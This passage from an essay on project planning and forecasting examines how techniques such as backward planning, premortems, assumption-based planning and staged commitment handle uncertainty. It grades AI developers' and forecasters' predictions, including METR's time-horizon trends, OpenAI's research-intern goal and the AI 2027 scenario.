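An uplift corrects the estimate without changing the plan. Other techniques are meant to make the plan itself more realistic, which is useful when there is no record of similar projects.

The simplest method is to list the parts of a task before estimating it, so that fewer are left out. *Backward planning* cites two studies in which this approach reduced optimism and two in which similar approaches did not. Listing the parts seems to help less when there are few of them, when they look easy, or when the work is far in the future. It may even increase optimism, as asking people for a detailed, concrete plan sometimes has.

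People who plan backwards imagine the finished task, then the last step before it, and continue back to the present. In the first of the paper's four experiments, 232 students imagined that it was 2 p.m. and they had a dinner date at 8 p.m. They filled in a timeline of their preparations backwards, forwards or in any order they liked, then predicted when they would be ready.

People who planned backwards predicted later finishing times in all four experiments. Only the fourth compared predictions with reported finishing times, and there the backward planners were less biased. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar order makes people notice interruptions and missing steps. The result is promising for everyday tasks, but it comes from one test of accuracy and does not show that the technique would work for a railway.

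In a premortem, team members imagine that the project has already failed, independently write down the reasons, and then compare them. The OECD points out that this makes it acceptable to voice doubts, which could have helped in a team like Kahneman's. It rates the evidence for premortems and its other recommended practices as low to moderate in quality, and says that few experiments have tested them in public administrations.

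In some studies, people predicted later finishing times after thinking about what could go wrong, but in others they did not change their predictions. *Backward planning* suggests that people who want to finish soon may dismiss the obstacles they have just listed. A premortem could therefore produce a useful list of risks without changing the predicted finishing date. People were more willing to consider obstacles when they imagined the task from an outsider's point of view.

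Forecasters adjust their confidence when they state a probability, such as a 75% chance of finishing on time, and later learn how often such forecasts came true. A literature review that the OECD cites found that events people considered 90% likely happened only about 75% of the time. Experience alone does not seem to correct this overconfidence. In one study, civil servants became more overconfident with each year of service.

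Training can help, at least with forecasts of public events. The Department for Transport's review describes a study of 399 political forecasters in which those trained in probabilistic reasoning were more accurate, with the use of comparison classes contributing most to the improvement. Political forecasters can learn within months whether they were right, but Hong Kong's road projects lasted nearly nine years on average, so an engineer working on one after another would see only four or five finish in a career.

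## Why forecasts worsen with distance, and how plans can allow for it

An uplift corrects for the usual error in a project's estimates, but it does not help with changes in the world while the team is working. A road that takes nine years to build has to suit the traffic nine years from now, so a planner can get the cost exactly right and still build a road that doesn't suit that traffic. Japan's Fifth Generation engineers reached their hardware target roughly on time, but by then ordinary computers had made their machines unnecessary. Forecasts of such changes tend to get worse with distance, and especially fast when something grows exponentially.

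### Small errors in a growth rate

A quantity that doubles every d months will have multiplied after t months by

2^(t/d)

Because the doubling time is in the exponent, a modest error in it becomes a large error in the result. METR's measurements of AI systems are a good example. METR estimates how long software tasks take skilled people, mostly by timing them, then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of this form:

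chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (T/H)^b)

Here T is the time a task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading this as the time an agent can work on its own, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

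In March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), updates the doubling time to about 3.6 months. The table shows how many times longer the horizon would become at each rate.

| Time ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Faster ÷ slower |
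|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 11 | 102 | 9.4 |
| 3 years | 35 | 1,024 | 29 |

A planner who picked the wrong rate would be off by less than a factor of two after six months and by a factor of 29 after three years. Even a much smaller error, such as assuming a doubling time of 4 months when the true one is 3.6, would make the three-year forecast half of what it should be.

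The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours. The comparison is loose because their tasks were new and harder.

Forecasts of a date worsen less with distance than forecasts of a level. Going from a horizon of 27 hours to one of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes about 6.2 doublings, or 22 months at the faster rate and 43 at the slower one. The slower rate always takes about twice as long, however distant the milestone, whereas the gap between the levels forecast for a given date keeps widening as that date gets further away. A planner can therefore say more about when a given capability will arrive than about what AI will be able to do in a given year, though a 21-month difference is still enough to ruin many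 plans.

### Which trend to extend

Even with good data, a forecaster has to decide which part of the past to extend. In January, METR (2026) published revised horizons for 14 models and calculated the doubling time from different starting years. The last column extends each trend for three years.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth over the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 48-fold |
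| 2023 | 131 days | about 330-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 5,000-fold |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months, which alone lowers the first multiple from 48 to 35. The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's earlier set of tasks, with mostly the same models, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which would give 100-fold growth instead of 330-fold.

The more recent trends would have been the better guide in January, since November's figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) lies between them. But the most recent trend is not always the best one to extend, because it is based on the fewest models, and a short burst of progress can dominate it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2.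 Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through that easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the acceleration METR measured. It cannot explain the rapid growth since then, from one hour to 27.

The growth rate can also change for reasons that past trends don't reflect. The research group Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability sped up around the release of reasoning models in 2024, although it cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR later investigated the AI developer Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How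 is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). If that pace held for three years, Anthropic would make between 4.5 and 8.4 years' worth of progress at the old rate.

### Errors in the starting point

An error in today's level affects a forecast less than an error in the growth rate, because it does not compound. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically too long or too short. At the current rate of growth, an error of that size shifts every forecast date by about four months, whether the date is next year or in ten years.

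Some measurements are much less certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours for one model, which covers about 13 months of progress at the current rate.

The largest dispute is over whether the measured tasks resemble ordinary work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares estimates based on METR's data with figures from OpenAI's and Google's internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 and 41 times longer than the horizons the companies had observed. If that gap stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case forecasts of real work based on the benchmark will be further off every year.

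Results from METR's newer tasks partly support Naam. The tasks include work that calls for judgement, such as designing new tests for AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. A plan that relies on AI to write code should therefore use a different forecast from one that relies on it to choose research directions.

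### What is known about long-range accuracy

People have made many forecasts outside AI over the past century, but Muehlhauser (2019) concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that we can learn little from them about how quickly forecasts worsen with distance. He had searched for evaluations of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on behalf of a foundation that wanted to know how far to trust its own.

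Many of the forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Others are precise enough to check, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, when the true figure was about 6.1 billion. But it is hard to judge how impressive that is without knowing how confident the forecasters were, or whether extending the trend would have come just as close. Muehlhauser found that forecasters rarely gave probabilities and had little incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, the people behind the best-known exercises never went back to check their forecasts.

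The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts for probabilities on precise questions about world politics. The experts struggled to beat simple extrapolation, and their forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked. These results, published in 2005, are the usual evidence that experts cannot see far ahead. However, the forecasts Tetlock called long-term mostly reached only three to five years ahead, and Muehlhauser found that accuracy had fallen less over that time than people often assume. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues add in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) that the 2005 data had no direct bearing on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile.

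Tetlock and colleagues then scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Forecasters had estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997, how likely borders were to change. The researchers chose these questions to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, since such changes are uncommon and have known causes.

In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) measured how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not. For the nuclear forecasts, the score is the chance that a randomly chosen country that declared itself a nuclear power had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen country that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

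| Topic and forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, specialists and generalists | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Specialists ranked the countries almost as well over 25 years as over five. One explanation Tetlock and colleagues discuss is that building a bomb requires certain technology and a government that wants it, while borders change for many unrelated reasons. People who understand the causes of an event can forecast further ahead when those causes are regular.

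These scores somewhat overstate the forecasters' skill, because nobody needed expertise to rank Pakistan above Norway. The score also measures only the ranking, and forecasters can rank well while giving probabilities that are much too high. Here the probabilities were reasonable. The specialists' average 25-year forecasts for all 23 countries add up to about 3.8 new nuclear powers, and there were three: India, Pakistan and North Korea. But three events are very little evidence, and the specialists had also given Iran a 52% chance. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge small samples, crude measures of expertise and a rushed schedule.

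The study shows that some forecasts hold up for decades, but it gives little reason to trust forecasts of anything that changes quickly, because it kept only variables on which fewer than a quarter of cases changed in 25 years. By contrast, METR's time horizon grows tenfold in a single year at its current rate.

### Listing the assumptions that carry a plan

Planners can make a plan less dependent on forecasts even if they cannot make the forecasts much better. Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, starts from an existing plan. The planners list its assumptions and look for those that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning they could plausibly fail before the plan has been carried out. For each of these assumptions, they choose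 a warning sign to watch for. They also look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedges, which prepare for its failure.

The method would have suited METR's own set of tasks. In January 2026 METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. Just over three months later it had to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the best models were running out of tasks they could not do. An organisation building such tests might draw up this list:

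| Assumption | Warning sign | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| The longest tasks will stay too hard for the best models for a year | A new model completes half of them | Start writing much longer tasks now |
| Enough skilled people will attempt the long tasks | Few attempts succeed | Also collect experts' estimates of the time needed |
| Developers will allow testing before release | A major model comes out without it | Prepare to test the public version quickly |

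Shaping actions could include paying testers more or agreeing on access in advance. The second assumption was already weak in January, when METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The growth rate is useful for planning the first hedge. If the best model's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, tasks have to be about ten times longer than that horizon to stay above it for a year.

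Planners may underestimate how often assumptions fail, because small risks add up over the years as they do over the steps of a project. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a 1% annual chance of nuclear war would come to 63% over a century if the years were independent. Likewise, an assumption with a 10% chance of failing each year has a 41% chance of failing within five years. The plan needs a hedge against that failure, even though the assumption may look safe at every annual review.

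The main weakness of assumption-based planning is that people can list only the assumptions they notice. The Fifth Generation project depended on special hardware staying well ahead of ordinary processors, and its planners could have checked this assumption by comparing the two each year. The assumption is easy to see now, but in 1982 it may have seemed too obvious to write down. A warning sign is also useless unless somebody has both the job of watching it and the authority to change the plan.

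### Choosing a plan that works in many futures

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if superintelligence arriving in 2027 would leave too little time for it, and equally bad if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a procedure for meeting this kind of requirement when the people involved in a decision cannot agree on the probabilities.

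Analysts use a computer model to simulate how several candidate plans would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions under which each plan fails, change the plans to cope with those conditions, and run the model again. They want a plan that does acceptably well in most of the futures, even if another would do better in the one that seems most likely.

Suppose a company is deciding how large a data centre to build without knowing how fast demand will grow. It could build a large one, a small one, or a small one on a site with room to expand. The figures are profits in millions.

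| Plan | Slow growth | Medium growth | Fast growth | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | −40 | 50 | 120 | 70 |
| Small | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Small, with room to expand | 20 | 45 | 90 | 30 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future. If growth is slow, the large centre loses 40 while the small one earns 30, so the large centre's regret is 70. The expandable centre is not the best choice in any future, but it always makes a profit and its regret is never more than 30.

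This protection can lower average earnings. If the company knew that fast growth had a 60% chance and the other two scenarios 20% each, the large centre would earn 74 on average and the expandable one 67. A company with good grounds for those probabilities, and enough money to survive a loss, should build the large one. Accepting lower average earnings in exchange for protection makes sense when the probabilities are little more than guesses, as they often are beyond a few years.

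The procedure still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the futures and decide what counts as acceptable. A plan can do acceptably in a thousand simulated futures and fail in one that nobody modelled. The range of futures may also be so wide that no plan does acceptably in all of them. For example, a training course designed for AI that improves 35-fold in three years may teach nothing useful if AI improves 1,000-fold.

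### Committing in stages

A planner can also put off part of the decision until more is known. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 40% chance of returning 200, and otherwise returns nothing. Committing now produces an average result of

0.4 × 200 − 100 = −20

The sponsor should turn it down. But suppose a test costing 10 would show conclusively whether the project will work. The sponsor pays for the test, then spends the 100 only if the result is good:

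0.4 × (200 − 100) − 10 = +30

The test improves the average by 50. It costs 10 and saves an average of 60, because the sponsor avoids spending 100 in the 60% of cases where the project would fail. The project's chance of success stays the same. AI developers apply similar reasoning to risk when they make safety commitments that tie precautions to the capabilities a model turns out to have.

The advantage shrinks when the test or the sponsor is less reliable.

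| Situation | Average result |
|---|---|
| Commit without a test | −20 |
| Conclusive test | +30 |
| Test that gives no answer half the time, after which the sponsor stops | +10 |
| Test that is right 80% of the time | +10 |
| Test that is right 70% of the time | 0 |
| Conclusive test, but the return falls to 160 during the delay | +14 |
| Conclusive test, but the sponsor goes ahead whatever the result | −30 |

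The outcome in the last row is common. Kahneman's curriculum team got a test that took almost no effort when Fox told them how other teams had fared, but they carried on as before. The Swedish government can reconsider its transport projects every four years but drops few of them. A checkpoint that never stops a project only adds to its cost, so it helps to write down beforehand which result would end the project.

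Tests can also be too imprecise to show which of two growth rates is closer to the truth. After one year, a doubling time of 3.6 months produces about three times as much growth as one of seven months, but a planner who waited that long could not distinguish the two using a single measurement with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

Delay does the most harm when the project is already promising. With a 70% chance of success, the project is worth 40 on average without a test and 60 with one. If the return falls to 160 during the delay, perhaps because a competitor finishes first, the project is worth only 32 with a test, and the sponsor should commit at once. In a fast-moving field, the test may also be out of date by the time it is complete, since the time horizon would grow tenfold during a year-long test.

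Some preparations take so long that they have to start before anyone knows whether they will be needed. No one can build a power station or train a generation of specialists within months of a warning sign. Governments paid for COVID-19 vaccine factories before the trials had finished, knowing that some of the money would be wasted if a vaccine failed. The sensible compromise is often to start the slow and fairly cheap parts early, such as securing a site, and to delay the large spending.

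### Whether the methods help

There is little good evidence that assumption-based planning or robust decision making leads to better results. Water managers in the American Southwest have used robust decision making to prepare for an uncertain climate, which shows that organisations can apply it. It is much harder to establish whether it helped them, because the droughts they are preparing for may be decades away and nobody can observe how the same agency would have fared with a conventional plan. Organisations that adopt such methods may also have been better planners to begin with.

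The case for staged commitment is stronger, though much of it rests on arithmetic. Clinical trials provide some practical support, since researchers who already have an answer can stop early and save the cost of continuing. Norway's external reviews show that a checkpoint can improve a budget, but they don't show that the government stopped the projects it should have.

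## What AI developers planned and forecast, and what happened

AI companies have announced dates for their own research results and for the data centres their research needs. They and others have also forecast how fast the whole field will advance. The evidence on late projects applies fairly directly to the companies' research targets and to their building schedules, which also depend on contractors and power companies. It applies much less directly to forecasts of the field, which can come true through work the forecaster has no part in.

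### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set two target dates for automating the company's research. They wanted a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Altman called both dates "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), and wrote at the time that OpenAI might "totally fail".

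The intern was supposed to speed up human researchers significantly, but outsiders could not tell from that description whether it had arrived. In March 2026, six months before the deadline, Pachocki clarified that he meant a system that could take on tasks that would take a person a few days (The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*). On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

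OpenAI deserves some credit for making the length of the tasks public well before the deadline. But Pachocki's description in March did not include the words "well-defined" and "under human direction", which both make the target easier to meet. Hvylya's news report on the interview, *OpenAI sets September deadline for its first autonomous AI research intern*, described a system that would handle small research problems by itself. OpenAI also never specified how often the intern had to succeed.

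Most of the data OpenAI published in September concern how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, including any time they spent on hopeless approaches. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this measures the work handed to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

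Success rates are better evidence, and they generally rose between January and July. However, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A later update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents succeeded without help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
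| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A month after OpenAI declared the target met, its agents could finish only about a third of day-long tasks on their own. OpenAI therefore seems to have missed the target if an intern must usually complete a task of several days unaided, but may well have met it if a researcher can step in to correct the intern. METR's time horizon of 27 hours, or more than three working days, is more favourable, but it comes from tasks whose answers were easy to check. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

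OpenAI's researchers value the agents. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information before the deadline that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. These opinions are weaker evidence than the success rates, because the developers in METR's first trial also believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

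In September, OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards the March 2028 goal, but it has described that goal in several ways. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research together with its staff. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI could easily meet the June description without having the autonomous researcher that Altman and Pachocki announced in October 2025. Anyone who judges the goal in 2028 should start from the October wording, just as one measures a railway's overrun from the estimate at the decision to build.

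### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. This was wrong for the software industry as a whole. In October 2025, seven months later, Google said AI generated nearly half of its code, and Google was probably ahead of most companies.

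Amodei said the same month that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. He had not specified whose code he meant or whether to count code that programmers later threw away, so he and his critics could each interpret the prediction in their favor. Writing 90% of the code is also less than 90% of the work, because programmers still have to decide what to build and check the result.

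Anthropic's larger prediction, that "powerful AI" could arrive by early 2027, is still open. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says it should be more precise and include intermediate predictions that people could check sooner. The post argues that the prediction will probably fail, but it came out before METR found signs of a sharp acceleration inside Anthropic, so its reasons for doubt are partly out of date.

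### When the data centres opened

Two large data centres opened much closer to schedule than megaprojects usually do. In May 2024 Elon Musk told investors that his company xAI would have a supercomputer with about 100,000 chips running by the autumn of 2025. Crusoe, the builder of a campus in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses, planned to supply power to the first two buildings there in the first half of 2025.

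| Data centre | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus in Memphis, first 100,000 chips | Autumn 2025 | September 2024 |
| Abilene, first two buildings | First half of 2025 | September 2025 |

Colossus was about a year early, although Musk is the source for both dates and the site may not yet have had enough power to run every chip at once. xAI saved time by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. In Abilene, the first racks of chips arrived in June 2025, and Crusoe announced in September that both buildings were operating. The first phase was therefore either on time or about three months late, depending on whether the baseline refers to electricity or to working computers.

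Data centres consist largely of similar halls filled with identical equipment, so they should have small overruns if Flyvbjerg is right about modularity. But two famous sites are a poor sample, and companies have more reason to publicise a quick success than a delay. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved the completion of some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. Oracle denied delays at any site it needed to meet its contracts.

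By October 2025, OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to roughly 30 gigawatts of capacity, equal to about 25 campuses the size of Abilene. Altman hoped eventually to add a gigawatt every week at about $20 billion each, less than half the $47 billion per gigawatt implied by the existing commitments. We can infer very little from the first two buildings in Texas about whether that is possible.

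### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's AI automates coding in early 2027, and superintelligence exists by the end of that year. The scenario includes numerical predictions of measures such as test scores, revenue and computing power.

The writers did not expect every detail to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of them, guessed that the particular goals the AI develops in the story had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. The scenario was also faster than their median forecasts. They therefore graded it mainly by its speed, by comparing how far reality had moved along the predicted path. If something that the scenario places a year after publication really takes 16 months, the pace is 12 ÷ 16, or 75%. Assuming that the pace stays constant,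 one can then correct the scenario's later dates:

corrected date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) ÷ pace

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | Early 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so its adjusted forecast for the same two events was mid-2028 and mid-2030.

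The individual predictions varied widely.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

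The best coding score was 72% when the forecast began, so AI made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Computing power grew mostly as predicted, but the group thought no company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 in early 2025.

The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at either 104% or 66% of the forecast pace, depending on which forecast is used. The 104% figure compares actual progress with a central run of the group's forecasting model, and is the better guide to whether the model works. The 66% figure uses the graph the group published, which contained an error, but it is the fairer test of what readers were told.

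The worst score was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply to critics at Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers explained that most of this gap arose because, after writing the scenario, the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The error was therefore more in estimating the starting level than in forecasting later progress.

The 65% also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged within categories first and then across them, because 7 of its 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Counting each prediction equally would have given an average of 75% and a median of 84%. The group's choice is reasonable, since it was more interested in what AI can do with computing power than in how much of it companies have. But someone who wanted to show that the scenario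 was nearly on schedule could have weighted the same predictions equally.

In August, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and found a pace of 70% to 90%, using 75% for its main calculation. Progress probably sped up, but the two grades are not strictly comparable because the group changed its method. It dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 coding score that had been far behind, and began to score the uplift from public and internal AI systems separately.

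Some predictions about politics and society failed more clearly. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and rushes to acquire computing power in mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of that. The group called its forecast of rising public concern its biggest error, because a survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. Its estimate of China's lag was closer. It had expected China's best models to be about six months behind America's, and one analysis found a gap of about seven months.

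Outsiders have also compared the story with events. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by forecasters who had contributed to the original timelines, lists several parallels. For example, an AI in the scenario becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview model in much the same way in April 2026. FutureSearch admits that it cannot measure how many of the details were right. A reader who looks for matches in a long story will find some, which is a good reason to prefer the numerical predictions.

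### How the forecasters changed their dates

In 2025, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved their forecasts later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. The table gives their median dates for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
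| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median forecast was 2030, for a slightly more demanding milestone. Within 16 months he had moved it about two years later and then back again.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for the April revision in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. New models had kept up the fast growth in METR's time horizon, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Unlike the shorter doubling time, this change was based on an impression rather than on measurements. At a doubling time of four months, it alone brings the date forward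 by log₂(3) × 4, or about six months.

In August the group added two further methods, based on companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second method shows how much these forecasts depend on what is happening now. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

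Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, an uplift of 2, and that the amount by which the uplift exceeded 1 doubled every five months. He equated an automated coder with an uplift of 20. Reaching that would take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If the current uplift was only 1.2, the higher of the two estimates from METR's second trial, the date would move to about May 2029. If it was 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, the date would be about September 2027. The forecasters had to estimate the current uplift as well as its future growth rate.

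The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him more confident, but they are not fully independent because he chose the parameters for all of them. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and that Lifland saw some results before choosing his parameters for uplift. In August it also decided that its forecasts would assume development as fast as technically possible, without government intervention, so real dates could be later even if the forecasts are right.

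The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. Progress on this measure was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though in February it had been the slowest of the scenario's indicators.

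The update's writers all now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This milestone is harder to reach than the automated coder, and in August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The writers had not settled why their model was wrong, and the estimate that changed their minds comes from one company. If METR has overestimated the speed-up, the forecast dates could move later again.

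### What forecasters expected of 2025

The *AI 2027* group is small and its members influence each other. A 2025 AI Digest survey, whose results Epoch AI reviewed, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress that year. Most participants came through social media and a newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They expected faster progress than most people did, which could have led them to overestimate it.

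| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld, ordinary computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
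| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

Forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, overestimated it on SWE-bench, and were nearly right on the other two measures. Epoch AI found that participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy, because they disagree about what the scores mean for ordinary work.

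Part of the revenue error came from the starting value, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Even from that correct starting value, tripling, which was at the high end of what participants expected, would have brought revenue to only $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

Participants did worse on public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical risk to "high", which it did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from for these outcomes than for test scores.

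Other optimists have overestimated AI revenue growth rather than underestimating it. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, sketched AI revenue at an annual rate of about $100 billion. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* cites a March 2026 evaluation whose most generous estimate was about $60 billion.

### Whether late projects mean late AI

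Several companies are trying to build advanced AI, and its arrival date depends on whichever of them succeeds first. So although projects often run late, it does not follow that advanced AI will arrive late.

Suppose several laboratories each plan to reach a result in 12 months. The times they actually take are independent and follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 18 months and a σ of 0.5.

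| Laboratories | Median time to the first result | Chance of a result within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 21% |
| 2 | 14 months | 37% |
| 5 | 10 months | 69% |
| 10 | 9 months | 90% |

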